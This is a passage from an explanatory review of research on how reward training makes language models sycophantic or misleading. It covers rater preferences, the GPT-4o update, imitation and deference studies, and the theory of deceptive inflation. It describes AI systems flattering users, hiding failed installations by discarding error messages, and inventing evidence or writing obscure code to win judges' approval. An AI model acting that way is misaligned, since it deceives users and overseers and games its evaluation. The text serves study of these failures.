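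The fitted formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed the chance that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. The crowdworkers also favoured truthful responses.

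An effect of 6 points is about as large as the one in the worked example, where raters preferred agreement 55% of the time. But the analysis doesn't establish that the crowdworkers favoured agreement with false beliefs, because a response can also match a user's beliefs when they are true.

Sharma and colleagues tested how reward models score agreement with false beliefs, using 266 misconceptions. To make the agreement as convincing as possible, they had a model write 4,096 sycophantic responses to each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these responses above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without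 access to fact-checking tools also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

The gap between the two kinds of correction matters for the theory because tilt depends on the answers the base policy actually gives. If a model's corrections are curt, agreement may earn more reward than they do, even on a question where a fuller correction would have earned more than agreement.

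Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may not share the user's belief but still find the agreeing answer more supportive or kinder to the user's pride. Or the rater may hold the same misconception and think the agreeing answer is correct. In the second case, telling raters to value honesty would not help, because they would believe they were already rewarding it.

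If shared misconceptions matter a great deal, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the rater is then the person who holds the false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that reward training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent raters.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade how much responses in three preference datasets agreed with the user's claims, and whether those claims were valid. The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable of the two, minus how often it was the less agreeable, in percentage points.

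| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and they strongly prefer agreement with invalid moral claims, as the conjecture would predict. In Community Alignment, a study of diverse values in which annotators from five countries compare responses, the preference is slightly reversed. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, their instructions and the models that wrote the responses. HH-RLHF fits the conjecture less well, because its crowdworkers judged responses as if the requests were their own but showed only a small preference for agreement with these claims.

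Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple claim that annotators generally prefer flattery. In all three datasets, the two responses being compared were most often equally agreeable. When annotators preferred the more agreeable response, the user was often right.

Those cases could still cause trouble, because a reward model trained on many examples of users being rightly confirmed may learn to reward agreement in general, including with users who are wrong. Shapira and colleagues' theorem about mixed pairs doesn't cover this possibility, because it treats the reward for each prompt as if it were learned separately. Fein and colleagues found a sign that real reward models do link agreement with correct users to agreement with wrong ones. When they tried to remove the bias by editing a reward model's internal activity, they could not reduce agreement with wrong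 suggestions without reducing agreement with correct ones or causing some other harm. Positive tilt on a false belief can therefore arise even if no rater ever preferred a falsehood.

### How much agreement reward training adds

Shapira and colleagues prove their theorems for an ideal case with unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real preferences may also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model, for instance if raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers construct a four-answer example in which raters' bias on mixed pairs favours agreement, but the best-fitting reward model favours correction.

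They also prove how large the raters' bias must be to guarantee that the reward model favours agreement despite such errors. Suppose all the preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90%. If the reward model's predictions on mixed pairs are off by 1 percentage point on average, the bias must exceed 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.11. The worked example's 55% preference, a bias of 0.20, is enough. If the predictions are off by 2 points, the threshold rises to about 0.22, and a 55% preference no longer guarantees that the reward model favours agreement.

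The theory explains how rewarding approval can increase sycophancy but does not predict by how much. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that no one has yet measured how large such an effect is in actual RLHF systems. Experiments that follow a model through training give some indication of its size.

Sharma and colleagues tracked sycophancy during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The model became more likely to tailor its feedback to whether the user liked a text, and to repeat users' mistakes. But when they used the same reward model for best-of-N selection on answers from an earlier Claude model, the answers became less likely to repeat users' mistakes. One reward model can therefore increase or reduce the same behaviour, depending on the starting model, the prompts and the method of optimisation. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning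 began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed to its sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge, whose instructions either emphasised a value, such as supportiveness or social harmony, or favoured its opposite. Another model had written the instructions without mentioning sycophancy, but those for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, the copies rewarded for these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those rewarded for the opposites. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew during training. The effect was modest, and the researchers had picked the values because they seemed likely to produce it. When they chose 20 values at random, rewarding some increased inappropriate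 agreement and rewarding others reduced it.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to the idea that RLHF is the main source of sycophancy. They studied three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on each model's copies, which gave nine comparisons in total of sycophancy before and after preference training. Sycophancy rose in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In every comparison, the model's score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its score after preference training.

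One benchmark measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user pushes back. Preference training lowered that rate from 53.4% to 48.0% in SmolLM3 and from 50.9% to 45.1% in Tülu 3, and raised it from 60.5% to 63.8% in OLMo 3. Yet in the preference data for all three models, the chosen responses scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones on a measure based on the models' internal activity. This difference in the data is therefore not enough to predict that training will make a model give in more often. The same comparisons may reward accuracy more strongly than sycophancy.

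These results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' formula, in which the reward multiplies a tendency the base policy already has and can make it smaller or larger. But they count against assuming that a released model gives a sycophantic answer because raters rewarded such answers, since some of that agreement would have been there without the reward.

Agreement with users can also increase during reward training other than preference training. The largest late increase that Yang and colleagues found came in OLMo 3's final stage, which used automatically checked rewards. The model's rate of agreement with users' stated opinions on politics, philosophy and language technology rose by 11.7 points. No automatic test can mark an opinion on philosophy as correct, so the increase was probably a side effect of training on other tasks.

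Comparing training stages within one model can also miss the effects of rewards given earlier to other models. Much of the supervised fine-tuning data for these three models came from leading chatbots that had already been through preference training. If reward had made those chatbots more agreeable, the smaller models could have learned to be more agreeable by imitating them. Yang and colleagues could not test for this because the makers of the leading chatbots have not published enough detail about how they trained them.

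## Sycophancy in deployed assistants

Companies seldom publish enough about a released chatbot's training to connect its behaviour to a particular reward. A partial exception is OpenAI's May 2025 account of an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

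The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Adding a signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same, because the total reward depends on their relative weights. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.5 points above an agreeing answer, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer 1 point higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the correction leads by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points. At 40%, the agreeing answer leads by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1 points. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account does not give the real weights.

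OpenAI's standard tests of the new version looked good, but none of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of users on the old one. These users seemed to like the update, so OpenAI launched it, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it counted thumbs-up clicks as a sign of quality, and the update had trained the model to earn them.

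By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a release.

The episode is good evidence that the update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, but much weaker evidence that the thumbs signal was the cause. The rollback reversed every change at once. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said each change may have played a part. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but those tests didn't measure sycophancy, so they couldn't show which change was responsible. To find out, OpenAI would have to train versions that each leave out one change and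 compare how sycophantic they are.

### Why users' approval can sustain sycophancy

The favourable A/B test fits how people reacted to being told they were right in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first compared how often people and 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often.

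The study used three sets of prompts. On open-ended requests for advice, the models' endorsement rate was 48% higher than the human rate of 39%. This appears to mean 48 percentage points, because the paper labels each model's result with its difference from the human rate. On 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They endorsed 47% of the actions in the third set, which were harmful, deceptive or otherwise problematic.

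These rates leave out responses that neither clearly affirmed nor rejected the action. For the advice questions, a median of 885 out of 3,027 responses per model counted, so the reported rate covers less than a third of a typical model's answers. The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero because the researchers selected posts that the community had condemned.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, having preregistered their analysis plans. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a response that either affirmed or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model over eight rounds of live chat. The table shows how ratings from people who received sycophantic responses differed from ratings from people who received non-sycophantic ones.

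| Rating | Imagined disputes | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also rated the sycophantic responses as 9% to 15% better in quality. They trusted the sycophantic models more and rated their own likelihood of returning with similar questions about 13% higher. A friendlier tone did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and neither did telling them that a response came from a person instead of an AI system.

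The experiments had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took neutral responses as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from disapproving responses that made people doubt themselves. The experiments also mainly measured what people said they would do after one conversation, not what they later did.

A preference like this can affect training in two ways. If a developer uses the ratings as a reward, affirming answers score higher and training can amplify them, as the theorem about reward tilt describes. If a developer chooses between finished versions by their ratings or by how often users return, the developer may pick the more sycophantic version without changing any reward. Both were possible in the GPT-4o case. Cheng and colleagues think that optimising for user satisfaction has probably already made models more appeasing, but they did not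 test this by training a model on their participants' ratings. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", so many would have had no reason to rate the answers lower for flattery.

Who gives the ratings may matter a great deal. In the preference data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, Chatbot Arena users, who vote on answers to their own questions, preferred more agreeable responses by 7.8 percentage points for low-stakes claims and 16.3 points for high-stakes claims. Among the crowdworkers who produced HH-RLHF, the preference was smaller for high-stakes claims, at 2.9 points compared with 12.5 for low-stakes ones.

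### False facts, approval and praise

Sycophancy can mean endorsing a false claim, approving of a choice or praising someone's work. Only the first is plainly a false statement, and Cheng and colleagues mostly measured the other two.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses simple arithmetic to distinguish agreement from praise. If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees, it endorses a falsehood. If the user correctly believes the answer is 6, the model can confirm it but still praise the user excessively by calling the question truly insightful.

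Telling someone that they were right to skip a family wedding cannot be checked against a correct answer, and a vote on Reddit does not supply one. The approval is misleading if it depends on who is asking. The ELEPHANT benchmark, which Yang and colleagues used to compare training stages, tests for this by presenting a dispute twice, once from each party's side. A model that absolves both people has given at least one of them a verdict that it would not have given a bystander who had heard both accounts. Approval can also mislead by omission, a form of paltering in which every sentence may be true. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which could leave a user with a one-sided picture.

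Praise for work is often a courtesy that nobody takes literally. But it misleads a user who wants an assessment, for example before sending a manuscript to publishers, if the model would have rated the same pages lower had they come from someone else.

### Agreement learned by imitation

A model could also learn to agree by imitating polite text, without any reward for agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to produce the warmer answers. They used supervised fine-tuning, so no answer received a score.

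Before this training, the models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks. Afterwards, they rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between tasks and models, Ibrahim and colleagues put the average increase at 7.4 points. The increase was 11 points when users stated a false belief and 11.9 when they said they were sad.

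Three of the models were also trained on the same answers rewritten in a cold, terse style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models did about as well as before on mathematics and, except for the smallest one, on general knowledge, so a general loss of capability was not the cause either.

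A reward for warmth might have the same side effect, even if it never favoured a false answer over an equally warm true one. The falsehoods would then be by-products of the reward, like wrong guesses on a test that gives no credit for "I don't know". But all five models were already finished assistants when the experiment began, so it does not show how much sycophancy a model fresh from pretraining would acquire through imitation.

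Yang and colleagues tested three open models on advice and emotional support, both before and after preference training. On ELEPHANT's measures of how often a model validates users, avoids direct guidance and accepts users' framing, the pretrained versions scored 41% to 53%. After supervised fine-tuning they scored 75% to 84%, and preference training then changed the scores by 4 points or less.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that two kinds of sycophancy begin at different stages. They tested 13 versions of open models, from pretraining to release. Every pretrained model leaned towards an answer that someone in the prompt had endorsed, and more so for a professor than for a stranger who was usually wrong. The second kind, giving up an answer when the user objects, appeared later. When the user said only that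 they doubted the answer, pretrained models mostly kept it, while released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly. This tendency was present after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then weakened it in Tülu 3 and strengthened it in OLMo 2.

Other comparisons suggest a larger role for preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy in OLMo 3 emerged when its developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Six other methods of learning from such pairs produced at least as much sycophancy. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect, so the model may have learned sycophancy from pairs that did not look sycophantic. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*,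 Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that pretrained models generally yield to misleading hints much less than finished assistants do. That comparison does not separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of reward training.

Training after pretraining can remove most sycophantic agreement or make it more common. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared two Llama models that Meta built from the same pretrained model. Sycophantic agreement fell from 39% in Llama 3.1 to 3.5% in Llama 3.3, for which Meta had updated the later training. Zephyr, which its developers made from Mistral 7B with preference training, agreed sycophantically 3.6 times as often as Mistral 7B did.

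### Deference and obedience

Some agreement is reasonable, because users often have information that a model lacks. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy about facts is largely this useful habit carried too far. They tested two versions of GPT-5.6 and two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions that the models had previously answered correctly. They added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer and varied who made it.

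The models followed experts, reference works and lookup tools far more often than they followed the user. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. But an unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

In another test, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private fact-checker would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that these models agree in order to please whoever will see the answer. It is weaker evidence against the idea that reward training caused the agreement, because a habit strengthened by approval during training could persist even when the user won't see the answer. The instructions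 may also have masked a difference, since the researchers told the models in both cases that their score depended only on being correct.

These models followed users' false claims despite explicit instructions that only accuracy counted, so treating "I think the answer is B" as a request to answer B is unlikely to be the whole cause. Instructions do have some influence, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that telling models to be warm could also raise their error rates, though less consistently than fine-tuning did.

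Reasonable deference does not fully explain sycophancy either. Someone weighing evidence should give up a shaky answer more readily than a firm one. Yao and colleagues found that when a user replied to a correct answer by suggesting a different one, the released versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral gave up nearly all of even their firmest answers. Qwen2.5, by contrast, gave up almost all of its shakiest answers but only about a quarter of its firmest. These were small models that answered with a single letter, and models that reason before answering may respond differently.

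### What models represent while they agree

Both studies measured deference on questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested otherwise. By the test of operational belief, then, the model was not simply mistaken when it agreed with the user. Researchers have also examined models' internals for signs that they still represent the user's claim as wrong while agreeing with it.

Pandey studied attention heads, components that carry information between parts of a text, in 12 open models. In each model, many of the heads that responded most differently to true and false statements were also among those that responded most differently to correct and mistaken users. When Pandey disabled these shared heads in a small Gemma model, its sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging facts hardly changed (69% to 70%). Pandey concludes that the models detect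 a user's error but agree anyway.

The experiment shows that these heads help the model resist false claims. Since the model remained accurate without them, they probably connect its judgement to its reply rather than contain the judgement. Pandey also says that the internal signal does not amount to conscious knowledge or an intention to lie. When models agreed with opinions, which have no correct answer, many of the same heads were active but their output was unrelated to the signal for factual error.

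Pandey used preference training to discourage sycophancy in two models. The rate fell from 28% to 2% in one and from 52% to 28% in the other, but the models' internal distinction between true and false claims remained about as easy to detect as before.

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, its agreement with a wrong suggestion may develop during the reasoning. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity could predict this agreement. Predictions made before the reasoning began were right only 55% to 68% of the time, not far above chance, and accuracy rose by 8 to 18 percentage points as the reasoning went on. Internal activity was a much better predictor than the written reasoning for one model based on Llama, but the written reasoning was better for Falcon-H1R. Written reasoning therefore does not reliably show whether a model is about to agree.

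### Rates in recent models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues (October 2026) measured how often 14 released models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, endorsed a user's claim or let it pass when they should have challenged it. The rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. On average, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those who seemed open to it. A lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

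Many assistants receive a profile of the user along with the question. Adding a one-paragraph profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The users were synthetic and the researchers designed the prompts to elicit sycophancy, so the figures do not measure how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use.

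A model can have a low rate of adopting users' suggestions because it is reluctant to change its answer for anyone, as Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's figures for newer models show. On a set of questions where the user was right half the time, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 was therefore reluctant to change its answer even when it was wrong. Prompts that told models not to defer to the user also made them less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. A developer who rewarded a model only for disagreeing with mistaken users could end up making it resist valid corrections too.

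## What happens when the judge cannot check the answer

Raters who care only about accuracy can still reward a falsehood if they see no evidence that it is false. Sycophancy depends at least partly on people liking agreement, but when the judge cannot check the work, there is pressure to mislead even without that bias, as happened with the booking assistant.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out mathematically what RLHF produces when evaluators see only part of what a system did.

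### Rewarding apparent value

Lang and colleagues consider an agent that performs a task while an evaluator sees only a partial record of it, such as a log file. Several histories could have produced the same log. The evaluator assigns a probability to each history and values the log at the average of the histories' values, weighted by those probabilities. The evaluator usually prefers the higher-valued of two logs, with a probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula.

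The developers then train a reward model on these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. The reward model learns the apparent value of the agent's work, which may be higher or lower than its true value. The overestimation error is how far the apparent value exceeds the true value, and the underestimation error is how far it falls short. If a job is worth 3 points but looks worth 5, the overestimation error is 2 and the underestimation error is 0. A policy, the agent's whole way of choosing actions, can produce different results on different occasions, so its errors are averages.

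A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it has both a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value. The evaluator overrates the work more, and the reward goes up. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower true value, which means the agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

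The main theorem in "When Your AIs Deceive You" assumes that the same events always produce the same record. Under that assumption, if training on apparent value favours a policy that is not truly best over one that is, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the rejected one.

The proof rests on an identity that holds for any policy:

average overestimation − average underestimation = apparent value − true value

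The favoured policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the rejected one, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. This difference equals the judge's overestimation minus the judge's underestimation, so the favoured policy must produce more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation with a higher apparent value is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower true value is called overjustification.

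This proof refers only to the evaluator's beliefs, not to anything the agent believes or wants. In the accompanying simulations, the agent is little more than a list of the highest-scoring action in each situation. The theorem can therefore explain how reward produces misleading conduct, but it gives no reason to think that the agent pursues or wants approval.

### The discarded error message

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent has to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on the card. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, install CUDA normally, or install CUDA with an added instruction that discards error messages. A normal installation logs both success and failure. With the added instruction, a success still appears in the log but a failure does not, so the log of a failed installation looks exactly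 as it would if the agent had stopped after the drivers.

Installing the drivers alone is worth 1 point, and installing CUDA as well is worth 11. If the CUDA installation visibly fails, the total is −4. If it fails and the agent has discarded the error, the total is −4 − r, where r measures how much the user minds the concealment.

Suppose an evaluator sees a log that mentions only the drivers, and suspects with probability s that it conceals a failure. The apparent value of that log is

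(1 − s) × 1 + s × (−4 − r) = 1 − s(5 + r)

Concealing a failure earns more reward than showing it whenever the evaluator values the short log above −4, the value of an honest error message. This happens when s, the evaluator's probability that the agent has hidden a failure, is below 5 / (5 + r). For r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. Even an evaluator who is 80% sure that the agent has hidden a failure values the log at −3.8, slightly more than the error message, because the log might have a harmless explanation and the error message confirms a failure.

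The threshold depends on how much the user minds concealment (r). At r = 5, concealment stops being advantageous once the evaluator's suspicion reaches 50%, and at r = 20, once it reaches 20%. The installation's success rate doesn't affect the threshold, because both ways of installing CUDA look the same when they work.

The table gives the values when the installation succeeds half the time and r = 1.

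| What the agent does after the drivers | True value | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and discards errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50% suspicion, training favours discarding errors, although logging them is actually better. The evaluator overestimates the discarding policy by 1.5 points on average, so this is deceptive inflation. At 90% suspicion, training favours logging errors honestly. When Lang and colleagues simulated training with an artificial evaluator, the learned policy switched from discarding errors to logging them at exactly the level of suspicion the formula predicts.

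More suspicion does not always help. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 point. But an evaluator with 90% suspicion values the resulting log at −4.4, because it looks like a concealed failure. Attempting the installation openly is worth −2.5, both in fact and to the evaluator, so training favours an attempt that will probably fail and that the user would not have wanted, which is an example of overjustification. With less suspicion, training favours concealment again. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads ordinary RLHF to the best policy.

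An agent can also be rewarded for work it never did. In another example, an agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The normal installation logs only errors, so silence could mean that NumPy installed smoothly or that the agent never tried. Suppose that the installation succeeds half the time, and that a detailed log of a success annoys the user enough to count as a loss of 1 point. If the evaluator thinks there is more than a 30% chance that silence means success, training favours skipping the installation. If the evaluator thinks the chance is lower, training favours the detailed log, which the user did not want.

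### What would close the gap

Apparent and true value would be equal if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge. An evaluator who knew that the agent always attempts CUDA and always discards errors would read a drivers-only log as a certain failure. At r = 1 they would value it at −5, below the −4 for a visible error, so hiding the error would no longer benefit the agent. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic. The agent's behaviour changes during training, and the evaluator's beliefs would have to keep up with it.

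Developers could instead build the evaluator's limited view into the training procedure, but this solves only part of the problem. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which ordinary RLHF chose a worse policy than the best available. A version that knew the evaluator's exact beliefs chose the best policy in three, once by luck. In the fourth, it still chose a policy that discards error messages. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent discarded errors, so the evaluator's choices cannot show how much each kind of success is worth. A reward model can fit every choice perfectly and still assign a very high value to success with errors discarded.

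*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests that developers should sometimes limit the reward model's input during training to what the evaluator saw. A reward model given the full record may detect an error that the agent hid from the evaluator and, because the evaluator approved the work, learn to reward hiding errors. The suggestion applies where the reward model is no better than the evaluator at interpreting any part of what the evaluator saw.

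The theorem concerns the policy with the highest possible apparent value, but does not show that real training reaches that policy. It includes no drift penalty and does not predict the size of the overestimation. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not calculate expected values or form beliefs about every detail of what happened.

Lang and colleagues also assume that the record depends only on events, not on what the agent says about them. But a chatbot often writes the report its user judges it by, as the booking assistant did. They give the example of a system that manages someone's investments and tells them the value is rising when it is not. Their theory leaves such cases out, although a system that can write its own report has more ways to raise its apparent value than one that can only hide an error message.

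### An experiment with human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to show that a similar effect occurs in ordinary training. Earlier experiments had often used prompts, training examples or rewards designed to bring out misleading behaviour. Wen and colleagues looked for such behaviour without that encouragement, and called it "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended").

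The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had to choose an answer and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, a set of difficult coding problems with an average of about 34 unit tests each. A 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek wrote the programs.

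The researchers trained the reading model twice, with a different reward model each time. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other from the general preferences of Chatbot Arena users. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). The programs' actual correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

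After training, 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering judged the reading answers, and 10 students experienced in Python judged the programs. The readers could consult the passage but had three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after reward training, and they earned more money for correct judgements.

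| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while the models' accuracy hardly improved. The last column is the judges' false positive rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how persuasive two wrong answers to the same question are. The rate rose by 18.3 points for programming and by 24.1 points for reading with the task-specific reward, where the judges ended up wrong more than half the time.

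The judges made more errors after the models were trained, even though they put in at least as much effort. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and tested them slightly more. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the setting, made more errors after training, so a few gullible people do not account for the change.

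The written arguments suggest that the effect came from the reading model arguing more coherently after training. The model made up evidence both before and after training, but its earlier inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the later ones fitted the answer they supported. In one case, a judge cited the model's invented statistics as a reason to believe a wrong answer about academic publishing. Before training, the model also sometimes began an argument by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and training made its arguments more consistent.

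After training, the programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on tests. One wrong program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. A program from before training was also wrong and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it was clearly laid out and often failed the first test a student tried.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and the judges' false positive rate rose much less than under the flawed rewards. This is evidence that the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made wrong answers more convincing. The evidence is weaker for the reading task, because the reward for correct answers ignored the quality of the argument. The resulting explanations were generally unconvincing, and many judges chose "unsure".

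### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the reading experiment. They reran the training with the original code and, as in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models each favored one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. Even the original study's starting model, before reward training, chose B for 88.5% of the questions.

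When Chandna and colleagues read the code, they found that it cut each story to a small fraction of its length before passing it to the model. They gave GPT-4o both versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to settle the question. It did not for 88.6% of the training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories, which researchers use to check progress during training, so the model being trained could only guess on most questions.

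The reward models had even less information, because they received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, not the story. They therefore could not distinguish invented quotations from real ones. In the earlier study that supplied the human judgements for the task-specific reward model, the judges also lacked the full story, but they had a tool for checking whether quotations were genuine. Some also heard arguments for both sides.

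Chandna and colleagues then corrected the setup for the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the answering model and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They also changed the prompts to make the answering model reason before choosing and to tell the reward model which quotations matched the story. The pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy disappeared. Accuracy rose from 49% before reward training to about 72% afterwards, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

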